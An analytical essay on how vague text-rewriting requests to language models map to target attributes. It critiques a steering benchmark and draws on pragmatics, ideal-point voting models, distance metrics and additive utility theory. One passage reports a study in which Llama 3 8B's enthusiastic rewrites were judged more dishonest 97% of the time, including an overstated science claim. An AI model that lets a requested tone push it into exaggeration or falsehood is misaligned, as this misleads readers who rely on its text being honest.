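| Average | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The same word leads to an average of 0.71 for e-mails and 0.56 for text messages, so the comparison class changes the result even though the listener reasons the same way. The calculation also produces borderline cases. Given the listener's updated beliefs about the threshold, the probability that an e-mail counts as formal is 21% at 0.3, 45% at 0.5, and 79% at 0.7.

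So a vague word can yield a definite distribution over scores. But this listener is guessing the score of an e-mail that already exists, and can rely on how common each score is. A model that reads "make this more formal" has to guess what score the user wants. If the e-mail scores 0.5 for formality, the request leaves 0.7 and 0.9 as candidates. E-mails at 0.7 are twice as common as e-mails at 0.9, but that doesn't mean twice as many users want one.

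### Where "slightly" ends

Chang and colleagues avoid the guessing by choosing the target first and then picking the word that goes with it. Their definitions look like this in raw units:

| Wording | Change on the scale | Reading difficulty | Formality | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "slightly more" | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1 to 2 grades | 3 to 6 points | 143 to 286 words |
| "more" | 0.2 to 0.5 | 2 to 5 grades | 6 to 14 points | 286 to 716 words |
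| "much more" | 0.5 to 0.7 | 5 to 7 grades | 14 to 20 points | 716 to 1,002 words |

The comparison class for every request is the sample of texts that set the scale. A user who asks for a 100-word note to be "much longer" is presumably thinking of notes, but these definitions require more than 800 words.

The source text also limits which degree words can occur. A text at 0.4 on formality can't drop by more than 0.4, so the benchmark never pairs it with "much less formal", though a user might ask for that. The news story that a trained model turned into slang started at 0.568, so "much more informal" could only mean a score between 0 and 0.068, a range of about two raw points at the bottom of the scale.

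Chang and colleagues report results in bands with boundaries at 0, 0.2 and 0.5 in each direction, so any increase between 0.2 and 0.5 satisfies "more formal". The main results therefore test whether a text reached a region, at least for the attributes named in the prompt.

This concession is large. If a request names three attributes without a modifier, and the source text has enough room on each axis, the acceptable region is a cube with sides of 0.3. Two rewrites in opposite corners of it are 0.52 apart, which is more than the median steering error of Llama 3.3 70B, 0.452. If the benchmark had scored exact points, even a model that always hit the centre of the cube would have had an average error of 0.14, because it could not have known which point the designers had chosen. Using bands removes that penalty, so the remaining error is stronger evidence that the model failed.

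The bands impose sharp boundaries on vague words, though, so increases of 0.19 and 0.21 fall in different bands while 0.21 and 0.49 share one. The designers also set these boundaries without data from users on where "slightly" ends. The boundary at 0 causes another problem, because an attribute that should stay the same has a requested change of exactly 0, which is the border between "slightly less" and "slightly more". If the scoring program puts 0 in the upper band, it counts a small rise as no change and an equally small fall as an error. If 0 gets its own band, almost any rewrite will fall outside it.

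The training objective, as Chang and colleagues write it, penalises the squared distance to the exact target coordinates, which the prompt describes only as "more" or "much more". A model trained this way will tend to learn the typical change behind each phrase, which is around 0.35 for "more" when nothing caps the target. Some of the large drop in miscalibration after training may therefore come from learning what "slightly" and "much" mean in this benchmark, and a user may mean something else by them. It is hard to say how much of the drop this explains, because the model also stopped copying its sources.

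One of the prompts Chang and colleagues tested gave the request on a scale from 1 to 10, and it brought only minor improvements. This is some evidence that vague wording isn't the models' main obstacle, since numbers should help a lot if it were. But the bands had already discounted most of the error that vagueness causes, and "7 out of 10 for formality" isn't very clear either unless the reader knows what a 1 and a 10 look like.

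### What an unmentioned attribute means

A user who asks for a harder text and says nothing about its formality could mean at least three things:

- **Keep it.** The formality should stay where it was.
- **I don't care.** Any formality will do.
- **Do what fits.** The formality should suit a text of the new difficulty.

Chang and colleagues assume the first when they copy the source's value into the target. The choice matters a good deal in the example from the beginning, where the source was at (0.2, 0.3) on difficulty and formality and the user wanted a difficulty of 0.6. Suppose texts of that difficulty usually have a formality of 0.5. The table compares the model's output with a rewrite that changes only the difficulty.

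| Meaning of silence | What is on target | Error of (0.5, 0.6) | Error of (0.6, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.316 | 0 |
| I don't care | (0.6, anything) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Do what fits | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.141 | 0.2 |

On the last reading the order reverses, and the rewrite with no side effect is the worse of the two.

Neither "keep it" nor "I don't care" is the right reading of every attribute a user leaves out. A text has far more attributes than anyone could list, and a model that kept all the unmentioned ones fixed couldn't change anything. Making a text longer, for example, also changes the number of sentences, the reading time and usually the number of different words. But users do care about some attributes they don't mention. Somebody who asks for a shorter complaint letter would object if the new version rhymed.

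People probably switch between these meanings depending on the attribute and the purpose. An editor who makes a leaflet easier to read may need extra words to explain its terms, and most clients would accept the added length. A client who has only one printed page would not, but might not think to mention that limit until the draft exceeded it.

The main results avoid this problem because their prompts forbid any other change. That instruction would be redundant if everybody already read an unmentioned attribute as "keep it", so including it suggests that not mentioning an attribute isn't enough to keep it unchanged. The user who wanted a ninth-grade reading level also said that the meaning should not change. People do say redundant things, so this is only weak evidence.

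### Words that bring other qualities with them

A user's silence about other qualities is even harder to interpret when the quality they name usually comes with some of them. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) compares the qualities people expect to go together with those that go together in a model's writing. Its method, TED (thesaurus error detector), builds one thesaurus for the model and another for people, then looks for pairs of words on which the two differ.

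The model's thesaurus comes from its own edits. Jones and colleagues had a model answer 100 ethical questions and then edit each answer to be, say, more enthusiastic. They next computed how to nudge the model's internal numbers for a plain "edit this" prompt so that the enthusiastic version became more likely:

$$e(w) = \nabla_{x} \log p(o_w \mid x)$$

Here $o_w$ is the text that the model wrote when asked for the quality $w$, and $x$ is the set of numbers that represents one word of the plain prompt. The gradient $\nabla_x$ is the direction of change in those numbers that raises the probability fastest. Averaging the gradient over the 100 questions gives one direction for each quality word $w$. For Llama 3 8B, two quality words count as similar if the cosine of the angle between their directions is at least 0.98, and as dissimilar if it is below −0.5.

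For the human thesaurus, Jones and colleagues recruited ten people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, after a test to screen out random and AI-written answers. The annotators answered questions of the form "If you told someone to make a text more professional and it came back more disrespectful, would that be expected, unexpected or neither?" Labelling all 27,084 possible pairs would have cost too much, so they saw only the 1,260 marked in the models' thesauruses as clearly similar or dissimilar. Three people labelled each pair, and the pair counted only if all three agreed. GPT-4 also labelled pairs to make a cheaper second version of the thesaurus.

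When two words are similar for the model but people don't expect them to be related, the pair predicts an unwanted side effect. To test these predictions, Jones and colleagues asked the model for 100 articles, letters and reports with and without the first word in the prompt, and GPT-4 judged which text had more of the quality named by the second. In the best-known result, GPT-4 rated Llama 3 8B's enthusiastic texts as more dishonest than its plain ones 97% of the time. One enthusiastic article about the James Webb Space Telescope announced water vapour on Mars as a major breakthrough in the search for life.

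The 97% figure comes from a comparison, so it doesn't mean that 97% of the enthusiastic texts contained lies. The prompts also asked for "maximally" enthusiastic text, and a request for slightly more enthusiasm might have a much smaller effect. The pair came from the thesaurus that GPT-4 labelled, not the human one. Still, pairs chosen without looking at the model averaged only 37% in the same setting, so 97% is far above what the judge would report for an arbitrary pair. In a check on 200 comparisons, GPT-4 matched the majority of three human annotators 84% of the time, while individual annotators matched that majority 91% of the time. The models in the study are small and old, and a current one may well produce text that is both enthusiastic and honest.

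We can learn more about what requests mean from the opposite kind of disagreement, which Jones and colleagues call an inadequate update. People expect one quality to come with another, but the model's thesaurus lists the two as dissimilar. The table shows some pairs on which all three annotators agreed, with the share of the model's texts that had the expected quality.

| Requested | Annotators also expected | Delivered by Llama 3 8B | Delivered by Mistral 7B |
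|---|---|---|---|
| professional | terse | 44% | 42% |
| evidence-based | formal | 90% | 96% |
| evidence-based | dry | 81% | 88% |
| scholarly | formal | not tested | 99% |
| polite | formal | not tested | 45% |

This is weak as a list of model failures, because the models usually did what people expected. On average, the predicted failure occurred in only 28% of Llama's texts and 30% of Mistral's. The annotators' answers are more interesting. Three annotators agreed that making a text more professional should also make it terser, although the request doesn't mention length. In a space with axes for formality and length, "more professional" would then mean moving along both. A benchmark that translated the request as "more formal" and kept the original length as the target would count the expected shortening as a side effect.

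People may expect a change without wanting it. For example, someone may expect evidence-based writing to be dry and be delighted when it isn't. The annotators also saw only the pairs that the models' thesauruses had picked out, so we can't tell from their answers how many everyday words carry such extra expectations. But some words do, so we can't always assume that users want the attributes they don't mention to stay the same.

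### "More awesome"

Some requests don't give a direction. In the chat logs that Chang and colleagues searched, some users asked for a text to be made clearer, more aggressive, more scientific, more modern, allegorical or "textbook-like". Each of these requests names a quality that somebody could try to score. The underspecified requests name no such quality. One user typed "more awesome" and also asked the model to "make X better", and others asked it to "change the format more" or to rewrite the text again.

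"Make it better" is hard to turn into coordinates because quality may not match any of the measured attributes. In Carroll's study of prose, none of the counts correlated with the judges' overall evaluation of a passage. If the same is true for chatbot users, no single direction among the benchmark's four attributes corresponds to "better", and the right change depends on what is wrong with the particular text.

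A user who types "again" has seen a rewrite and doesn't want it. This rules out one point, and perhaps the points near it, but doesn't indicate where the target is. When someone types "write less formal" after reading a first draft, as one user in the logs did, they mean less formal than that draft. A program that measured the change from the original source would put the target in the wrong place.

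Chang and colleagues tested a vague prompt that asked only for "higher-quality" text or something similar, and still scored the rewrites against a hidden target on three attributes. They meant this as a naive upper bound on steering error, which makes sense because the prompt contains no information about the target. But the error doesn't measure whether the rewrites were any good, so someone who asked for a higher-quality text could be very happy with one that scored badly.

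### A distribution in place of a point

A defender of the attribute space can accept most of this and reply that a request specifies a probability distribution over targets. "More formal" spreads the probability over a range of scores. If the user doesn't mention an attribute, its distribution is a mixture, with perhaps a 60% chance that it should stay the same and a 40% chance that it should change with the others. "More professional" gives a distribution in which formality goes up as length goes down. Even "more awesome" gives a distribution, though a very wide one.

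This reply fits the framework well, because the framework already contains the necessary parts. Chang and colleagues describe users as people who have a target $z^*$ and put it into words $x$ with probability $P(x \mid z^*)$. Bayes' rule turns this around:

$$P(z^* \mid x) \propto P(x \mid z^*)\, P(z^*)$$

The probability of a target, given the words, depends on how likely a person with that target is to choose those words and on how common the target is. In the benchmark, the words come from a template and the targets from a sampling procedure, so all targets within a band are equally likely. Lassiter and Goodman's approach would replace the template with a speaker who chooses words for a reason, and the probability would then fall gradually at the edges of each band.

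The probabilities in the formula have to be estimated separately. The benchmark spreads its targets evenly by design, but real users' wishes surely aren't evenly spread. Researchers could estimate $P(x \mid z^*)$ by showing people a source text and a finished rewrite and asking what they would have typed to get that rewrite. For example, they could test whether people would ask for "slightly longer" to get a 10% increase in the length of a short note. Estimating how common each target is would be harder, since chat logs don't record the wishes behind users' words.

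A distribution can also represent two different kinds of request in the same way. One person who types "more formal" wants the register of a particular employer and would reject anything else, so the target is a point whose location the model is uncertain about. Another would be equally happy with any formality score from 0.5 to 0.8, so the target is the whole range. A uniform distribution from 0.5 to 0.8 could describe both. But if a rewrite is graded by its expected distance to a point drawn from that distribution, the second person's rewrite can never get a perfect grade, even when it falls within the range they wanted. Asking people to compare two rewrites from the same range would help distinguish these cases.

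The best response to a distribution may also be a text that nobody wants. Suppose half the people who ask for a "more professional" version of a text with a length of 0.5 want it cut to 0.2, and the other half want it expanded to 0.8. A model trained on squared distance, as in the objective above, does best by leaving the length at 0.5. The expected squared error is 0.09 there and 0.18 at either length people want. With plain distance, every length from 0.2 to 0.8 has the same expected error of 0.3. A human editor who saw both possibilities would ask the client which one they meant.

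## Distance from the target and trade-offs between attributes

Once the client has answered, the editor knows the target, but probably no draft will match it exactly. One draft may have the right tone but run long, while another is the right length but a little stiff. Steering error is the straight-line distance from the target, so using it to compare drafts assumes that the user prefers the closer one. Psychologists and political scientists have studied assumptions of this kind since the 1950s.

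### Ideal points

The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed that people and the options they choose between can be represented as points in the same space. Each person has an ideal point, the location they like best, and prefers option A to option B exactly when A is closer to that point (Tversky, 1992, *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*). In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs popularized a similar idea in politics, in which parties lie along a line from left to right and voters choose the nearest one.

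Suppose a user compares drafts of 100, 300 and 800 words and prefers the one closest to the length they want.

| Length the user wants | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Under 200 words | 100, 300, 800 |
| 200 to 450 words | 300, 100, 800 |
| 450 to 550 words | 300, 800, 100 |
| Over 550 words | 800, 300, 100 |

The boundaries are the midpoints between pairs of drafts. There are six ways to rank three drafts, and the two missing from the table put the 300-word draft last. No length is closer to both 100 and 800 than it is to 300, so a user with an ideal length can't rank the 300-word draft last. As drafts are added, the share of rankings that are possible shrinks. *Ranking Patterns of the Unfolding Model and Arrangements* (Kamiya, Orlik and colleagues, 2004) gives the number of possible rankings of $m$ options on a line as $m(m-1)/2 + 1$. For five drafts, that is 11 of the 120 rankings.

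Coombs called his method unfolding because a person's ranking is like the line folded at their ideal point. Given rankings from many people, the method recovers the order of the options along the line and some information about the sizes of the gaps between them, even if the analyst doesn't know what the attribute is.

The ideal-point model rules out fewer rankings as the number of dimensions grows. With $m$ options in a space of at least $m-1$ dimensions, every ranking is possible, and Kamiya and colleagues remark that the model is then not interesting at all. In a space of four attributes, any ranking of five drafts therefore fits some ideal point, unless the drafts are arranged in a special way, so such a ranking could not refute the model. The ideal point may, however, lie outside the benchmark's range.

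The model is even more flexible if the analyst can also choose where to put the options. Zeitlin and Coupette (2025), in *Real Preferences Under Arbitrary Norms*, prove that a space with one dimension per person can then reproduce everyone's rankings of any number of options. So a good fit is weak evidence for the model when a space with many dimensions is learned from the rankings themselves. The framework of Chang and colleagues is easier to refute because its formulas fix each draft's position before anyone ranks it. In politics, where the model has often been used, Zeitlin and Coupette cite a growing body of work in which straight-line distance in a few dimensions fits poorly.

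### What a straight line assumes

Coombs's idea is only that being closer to the target is better. Measuring closeness by straight-line distance also requires assuming that too much of an attribute is as bad as too little, that every attribute has a fixed weight, and that an error on one attribute matters equally whatever the values of the others.

Preference for an attribute does not always have a single peak. Tversky notes that people want more money and less pain, and they likewise want fewer spelling mistakes, which a target of zero can represent. Coombs explained peaks in the middle by proposing that "good things satiate" while "bad things escalate". Extra detail in a text, for example, is useful at first but gradually becomes less so, while the reader's impatience keeps growing.

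This explains the peak but doesn't make it symmetrical. Suppose the value of a text with $x$ hundred words is $32\sqrt{x} - x^2$. The first term is the benefit of detail, and the second is the effort of reading it. The best length is 400 words, with a value of 48. The value is 31 at 100 words and 35.7 at 700, so being 300 words short lowers the value by 17, while being 300 words over lowers it by about 12. A strict word limit makes going over worse than falling short, since an application could be rejected for being twenty words over, while being twenty words under would hardly matter.

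A benchmark averages errors over many requests, so it also needs more than a ranking of drafts. In a plain average, one perfect rewrite and one that misses by 0.4 count the same as two that each miss by 0.2. A user who barely notices an error of 0.2 but throws away a draft at 0.4 would much prefer the second pair. Squaring the errors, as Chang and colleagues do in training, gives the second pair a lower total, 0.08 against 0.16. Squaring doesn't change which of two drafts is better for a single request, but it can change which of two models scores better overall.

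### Changing the scale changes the winner

Suppose the target is a reading grade of 8.9 and a length of 400 words. Draft A has the right length but is two grades too easy. Draft B has the right grade but is 200 words too long. The table shows how far each draft is from the target when length is scaled as in the benchmark and when it is scaled using an invented scale based on e-mails.

| Length scale from 0 to 1 | Draft A | Draft B | Closer draft |
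|---|---|---|---|
| 78 to 1,509 words (benchmark) | 0.20 | 0.14 | B |
| 50 to 550 words (e-mails) | 0.20 | 0.40 | A |

The drafts and the user are the same in both rows. Only the sample of texts that set the scale has changed.

Choosing a scale is equivalent to choosing weights. A weighted distance has the form

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i\,(\hat z_i - z^*_i)^2}$$

and doubling the units on an axis has the same effect as multiplying its weight by four. Chang and colleagues leave this choice to their sample of texts, since they give all the rescaled attributes the same weight.

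Political scientists estimate the weights from people's choices instead. Stoetzer and Zittlau, in *Multidimensional spatial voting with non-separable preferences*, fitted voting models with an economic axis and a cultural one. In their simpler model, American voters in 2008 had weights of 0.81 on the economic axis and 1.77 on the cultural axis, while German voters in 2009 had weights of 0.80 and 0.14. If weights differ this much between electorates, there is little reason to expect a lawyer shortening a contract and a teacher simplifying a story to share the same weights. In *PAL*, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) learn users' ideal points for model outputs from comparisons. They call a known distance function a strong assumption and learn a suitable space from the same comparisons.

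Distance from the target depends on the shape of the scale as well as its units. For a 400-word target, 800 words is twice as far away as 200 on a scale that counts words. On a logarithmic scale the two are equally far, since one is double the target and the other is half. If a user's preference for a single attribute has a single peak, the scale can always be stretched so that equal distances above and below the target are equally bad. But another user with a different target may need a different stretch.

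### One big error or several small ones

Straight-line distance also counts one large error more heavily than several small errors with the same total. Suppose one draft is off by 0.5 on length and exact on the other three attributes, while another is off by 0.2 on all four. The straight-line distances are 0.5 and 0.4, so the second draft is closer. City-block distance, which is the sum of the errors, gives 0.5 and 0.8, so the first draft is closer.

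Both belong to one family. *REFRESH*, a paper on how people judge similarity, gives the weighted form:

$$d = \left(\sum_i w_i\,\lvert x_i - y_i\rvert^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}$$

Setting $r = 1$ gives city-block distance and $r = 2$ gives straight-line distance.

Psychologists such as Wendell Garner and Roger Shepard studied which of these matches human perception. They distinguished separable dimensions, such as size and shape, which people can attend to one at a time, from integral dimensions, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour, which people tend to take in together. Blunden, Wang and colleagues (2015) review the evidence in *Logical-rules and the classification of integral dimensions*. City-block distance generally describes similarity judgements better for separable dimensions, and straight-line distance for integral ones. People tend to sort objects by a single dimension if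 the dimensions are separable and by overall similarity if they are integral. Changes in a dimension people have to ignore slow them down more if the dimensions are integral.

These tests don't always agree, and many dimensions thought to be integral fit a distance somewhere between the two. People also differ in how they process these dimensions. Blunden and colleagues asked 16 participants to classify faces blended from four originals, on two dimensions that earlier researchers had considered integral. Some participants pooled the dimensions into one signal, while others processed them separately.

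Length and formality seem separable, since a reader can say "the tone is right but it's too long". *Processing bimodal stimuli* cites an earlier suggestion that city-block distance is the natural rule when people encode things in words, which also supports adding up the errors. Formality and reading difficulty may be closer to integral, because a stiff, difficult paragraph can give a single impression of heaviness. However, these experiments measure how different two things look, and a user may notice a difference without minding it. In research on preferences, *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (2022) cites several works that favour city-block distance for spatial models.

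If city-block distance is the right measure, the choice of axes matters even more than it did for side effects, because rotating the axes changes city-block distances but not straight-line distances. For example, rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns an error of 0.3 on one axis into an error of 0.21 on each of two axes, which raises the city-block distance from 0.3 to 0.42.

### When attributes can be valued separately

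All the distances so far assume preferential independence, which means that a user's preference about one attribute does not depend on the level of another. For example, a user who prefers a warm tone to a formal one in a short e-mail must also prefer it in a long one. This condition concerns what the user likes, so it can hold or fail whether or not length and tone are correlated in actual e-mails.

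Preferential independence is necessary for an additive utility, which gives each attribute its own value and adds them up. For a draft with tone $a$ and length $x$,

$$V(a, x) = f(a) + g(x)$$

Gérard Debreu (1960) and, independently, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey (1964) worked out when a person's preferences have this form. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa later turned the theory into a practical method for decisions with several objectives.

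With two attributes, preferential independence isn't enough. The preferences also have to satisfy double cancellation, which in its simplest form is a rule about indifference (written ~):

$$(a, y) \sim (b, x) \ \text{ and } \ (b, z) \sim (c, y) \ \Rightarrow \ (a, z) \sim (c, x)$$

An additive utility satisfies this rule. The two indifferences mean that $f(a) + g(y) = f(b) + g(x)$ and $f(b) + g(z) = f(c) + g(y)$. Adding these equations and cancelling $f(b)$ and $g(y)$ leaves $f(a) + g(z) = f(c) + g(x)$.

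The proof in the other direction builds a ruler out of trade-offs. Start with a draft $(a_0, x_0)$ and choose a slightly better length, $x_1$. Then find a tone $a_1$ that is worth exactly as much as that improvement, so that $(a_1, x_0) \sim (a_0, x_1)$. Call this amount one unit. Next find the tone $a_2$ and the length $x_2$ that are worth two units:

$$(a_2, x_0) \sim (a_1, x_1) \sim (a_0, x_2)$$

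If values add up, then $(a_2, x_1)$ and $(a_1, x_2)$ should both be worth three units, and the user should be indifferent between them. We need double cancellation to guarantee this. It implies that if $(a_2, x_0) \sim (a_0, x_2)$ and $(a_0, x_1) \sim (a_1, x_0)$, then $(a_2, x_1) \sim (a_1, x_2)$. Repeating the argument shows that the whole grid is consistent, so setting $f(a_i) = i$ and $g(x_j) = j$ orders every draft on it correctly. Smaller units extend the scale to drafts between the grid points.

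The proof also requires that a matching trade-off exist at each step and that a finite number of steps be enough to reach any level. The resulting values are unique except for the choice of zero points and a common unit. With three or more attributes that matter, double cancellation follows from preferential independence if that independence holds for every group of attributes, not just each one alone.

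The square of straight-line distance and city-block distance are both sums with one term per attribute. Neither distance can therefore represent the preferences of a user who violates preferential independence, whatever the weights and however the designer stretches each axis.

### Four apology e-mails

Suppose a user rates four versions of an apology out of 10:

| | Warm | Formal |
|---|---|---|
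| Short | 6 | 3 |
| Long | 5 | 8 |

It seems reasonable to prefer a warm tone for a short apology and a formal tone for a long one. A short note sounds sincere if it is warm but curt if it is formal, while a long apology works better as a proper letter. The preferred tone depends on the length, so tone is not preferentially independent of length.

An additive utility can't reproduce these ratings. It would give the pair "short, warm" and "long, formal" the same total as the pair "short, formal" and "long, warm", because each pair contains both lengths and both tones, but the actual totals are 14 and 8. The ranking alone rules it out, since both e-mails in the first pair rank above both in the second.

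The user may still have an ideal point. Set short and warm to 0, and long and formal to 1. Let $u$ be the difference between an e-mail's length and the ideal length, and $v$ the difference between its tone and the ideal tone. A distance can include a term that multiplies the two:

$$D^2 = 4u^2 + 4v^2 - 6uv$$

When $u$ and $v$ have the same sign, the last term reduces the distance. An e-mail that is both too short and too warm is therefore closer to the ideal point than it would be without that term. The distances match the ratings when the ideal point is at about (1.07, 0.93), which is slightly longer than the long e-mail and slightly warmer than the formal one.

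| E-mail | $u$ | $v$ | $D^2$ | 8.07 − $D^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, warm | −1.07 | −0.93 | 2.07 | 6 |
| Short, formal | −1.07 | 0.07 | 5.07 | 3 |
| Long, warm | −0.07 | −0.93 | 3.07 | 5 |
| Long, formal | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 8 |

Under straight-line distance, the drafts at a given distance from the target form a circle. When length and formality interact, as they do here, those drafts form a tilted ellipse, stretched along the diagonal between "short, warm" and "long, formal". Political scientists have had this way of measuring distance since 1970, when Davis, Hinich and Ordeshook included an interaction term in their model of voting. A user's intent can therefore still be represented as a point when attributes interact, but the attributes can't be treated as independent when measuring distance from it.

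The fit doesn't confirm every number in the formula, because the formula has more adjustable numbers than there are ratings. The ratings determine the −6 but not the two 4s. Replacing both 4s with 5 and moving the ideal point to (0.81, 0.69) fits the ratings just as well. Four ratings can therefore show that two attributes interact without showing where the ideal point is.

Because length and tone interact, steering error can be lower for the draft the user likes less. Suppose the ideal point is (1.07, 0.93), but the model returns an e-mail that is too short. The steering error is 1.07 for a formal version and 1.42 for a warm one, yet the user rates the warm one three points higher. By the tilted distance, the best tone is 0.125 for the short e-mail and 0.875 for the long one. When the length is wrong, a change in tone can therefore improve the draft even though it counts as a side effect.

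Different axes can also remove the interaction. The tilted distance above is equal to

$$D^2 = 0.5\,(u + v)^2 + 3.5\,(u - v)^2$$

The first term measures how far the e-mail's combined length and formality is from the ideal. The second measures the mismatch between its length and formality, and has seven times the weight. Tversky reports that Coombs and the fertility researcher Lolagene Coombs found something similar in preferences about families. Ideal points for the number of children and the balance between the sexes described people's wishes better than separate ideals for the number of boys and the number of girls.

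Changing the axes can remove the interaction between attributes from any tilted distance of this kind. But a user who types "make it warmer" is still referring to one of the original axes, and another user's preferences may tilt in a different direction, which would require different new axes.

### Two good styles and nothing between them

Somebody with no ideal point could give the same four ratings. A fifth e-mail of medium length and medium formality, at (0.5, 0.5), would test for this. It is halfway between "short, warm", rated 6, and "long, formal", rated 8. The tilted distance predicts a rating of 7.5 for it, or 8 if the ratings of 4 were 5 instead.

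Suppose the user gives it a 4, because it is too long for a quick note and too casual for a letter. No ideal point can explain that under straight-line, city-block or tilted distance. With all of these, the midpoint between two drafts can't be farther from the ideal than both drafts are:

$$\left\lVert \tfrac{a+b}{2} - z^* \right\rVert \le \tfrac12 \lVert a - z^* \rVert + \tfrac12 \lVert b - z^* \rVert$$

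The medium e-mail should therefore do at least as well as the worse of the other two, and get at least a 6.

An analyst could stretch the length and tone scales differently so that the medium e-mail no longer fell between the other two. This doesn't work with a single attribute. If someone wants either a one-line summary or a full report, and nothing in between, their preference has two peaks on the length axis, and stretching the axis can't merge them. The analyst could instead add an axis for how fully the text adopts one style, on which both good versions score high and the medium one scores low. A single point might then represent the intent, but someone would have to know about the new quality and find a way to score it.

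### Ways to describe an interaction

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, describes interactions without numbers. Craig Boutilier and colleagues introduced the idea in 1999. The network lists each attribute, the other attributes that affect preferences about it, and the preferred level in each case. The apology e-mails give four rules:

- If the e-mail is short, warm is better than formal.
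- If it is long, formal is better than warm.
- If it is warm, short is better than long.
- If it is formal, long is better than short.

We can establish each rule by asking one simple question, such as "For a short e-mail, would you rather it were warm or formal?" But the rules don't determine whether "short, warm" or "long, formal" is better, because each rule changes only one attribute, and changing one of these e-mails into the other one attribute at a time first makes it worse. The user's 6 and 8 contain information that the network doesn't.

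The number of questions depends on how many attributes affect each other. With ten two-level attributes, each depending on at most two others, a CP-net needs at most 10 × 2² = 40 comparisons, even though there are 1,024 possible versions of the text. This count applies only if the dependencies are already known, and finding them takes more questions.

A generalised additive utility still uses numbers, but it adds up values for small groups of attributes, which may overlap, as well as for single attributes. For instance, length and tone could share a table of values like the one for the apologies, while reading difficulty and lexical diversity each had their own. It can represent two peaks as easily as one. The table compares how many numbers each approach requires estimating for four attributes, with three levels each where the approach uses levels.

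| Description of the user's preferences | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|
| Straight-line distance (the target only) | 4 |
| Distance with a weight for each attribute | 8 |
| Tilted distance with all interactions | 14 |
| Additive utility | 9 |
| The same, with one interacting pair | 13 |
| The same, with every pair interacting | 33 |
| A separate value for every combination | 81 |

Estimating these values usually requires users to rate drafts or judge how much better one draft is than another, which is harder than choosing between them. Someone who wants an e-mail polished is unlikely to answer 33 such questions. A designer could estimate most of the values from many users and ask each new user only about the few that vary most from person to person, but this works only if people's preferences are similar enough.

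### How often preferences interact

Market researchers study such trade-offs with conjoint analysis. They show people products described by several attributes, such as size, price and brand, and use the choices or ratings to estimate how much each level of each attribute is worth. The simplest version is additive, meaning it sums these values and ignores interactions between attributes. Each interaction adds more numbers to estimate from the same answers, so leaving out small interactions can make predictions more reliable.

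Leaving out a large interaction can be badly misleading. In an additive analysis of the apology ratings, long e-mails average 6.5 and short ones 4.5, while warm and formal e-mails both average 5.5. Someone relying on these averages would conclude that the user doesn't care about tone, although changing the tone moves the rating by three points at either length.

Stoetzer and Zittlau found a real case of this. In their additive model of the 1979 Dutch vote, the estimated weight of cultural issues was zero. When they allowed an interaction with economic issues, the weight rose to 0.38. They ran the same comparison for two other elections, measuring interaction on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (a deviation on one axis can fully make up for an opposite deviation on the other).

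| Election | Voters | Degree of interaction | Correct predictions, additive | Correct predictions, with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 1979 | 529 | 1.00 | 49% | 50% |
| United States, 2008 | 1,133 | 0.67 | 75% | 76% |
| Germany, 2009 | 619 | 0.49 | 60% | 60% |

The interaction was statistically significant in all three countries, but only barely in Germany. Including it hardly improved the predictions, but it changed the conclusions about which issues mattered in the Netherlands and the United States. The Dutch estimate is so extreme that the ellipses around the ideal point almost collapse into a line, which means that voters were choosing on a single combined scale.

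Other political research also finds interactions. In *The merits of adding complexity*, Finke and Fleig (2013) call them widespread in European Union politics. *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* (2001) reports two survey experiments in which people's answers changed with the order of the questions. Interactions explained these changes, but political knowledge, party and ideology did not. Question order could also affect users' answers to a chatbot that asks about one attribute at a time. A user who has just chosen a short e-mail may ask for a warm tone, but might have asked for a formal one if the question about tone had come first.

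We can't tell from this evidence how often preferences about drafts interact. Voters choose between a few parties, and the axes in the voting studies broadly summarize many issues. The annotators who expected a more professional text to be terser linked tone to length, but nobody asked them whether their preferred tone would depend on the length.

An experiment on drafts would also need carefully chosen texts. In simulations by Stoetzer and Zittlau, when the parties' positions on the two axes were strongly correlated, leaving out a moderate interaction made the estimated weights about half their true size or 80% too large, depending on the interaction's direction. When the positions were uncorrelated, the estimates were less precise but right on average. The attributes of ordinary texts are often strongly correlated too, so it would be better to have users rate drafts written to cover every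 combination of attributes, including rare ones such as a short formal apology. Four drafts are enough to detect an interaction between two attributes, and a fifth in the middle can reveal a user with two favourite styles.

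## Whether users have a target before they see a draft

Experiments in which users rate drafts assume that the users already have preferences, and that another way of asking would reveal the same ones. Psychologists have had reasons to doubt this since the late 1960s. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviews the evidence and concludes that people often construct a preference while answering the question. If users do this with drafts, they may have no target when a model writes the first one.

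### The casino experiment

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran a classic experiment on the floor of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas and published it in 1973. They offered people pairs of bets like the one below, with chips worth 25 cents each. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 12 chips (11 chances in 12) | 24 chips (1 in 12) | +9 chips |
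| Long shot | 79 chips (2 in 12) | 5 chips (10 in 12) | +9 chips |

Each participant first chose which bet they would rather play. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. About half chose the safe bet, but 88% put a higher price on the long shot. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

These answers are inconsistent, and a person who acts on them can lose money. Suppose a woman would rather play the safe bet but values it at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. She should be willing to buy the long shot for 12 chips, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that for 8. She has then lost 4 chips without playing either bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic had shown in 1971 that people who stuck to such answers would keep losing money this way.

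The usual explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough for the odds. When they choose between bets, they focus more on the odds. In experiments Slovic describes, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a week's cinema pass, which are harder to confuse with a price.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They listed 13 objections, including that people might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They added incentives and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted.

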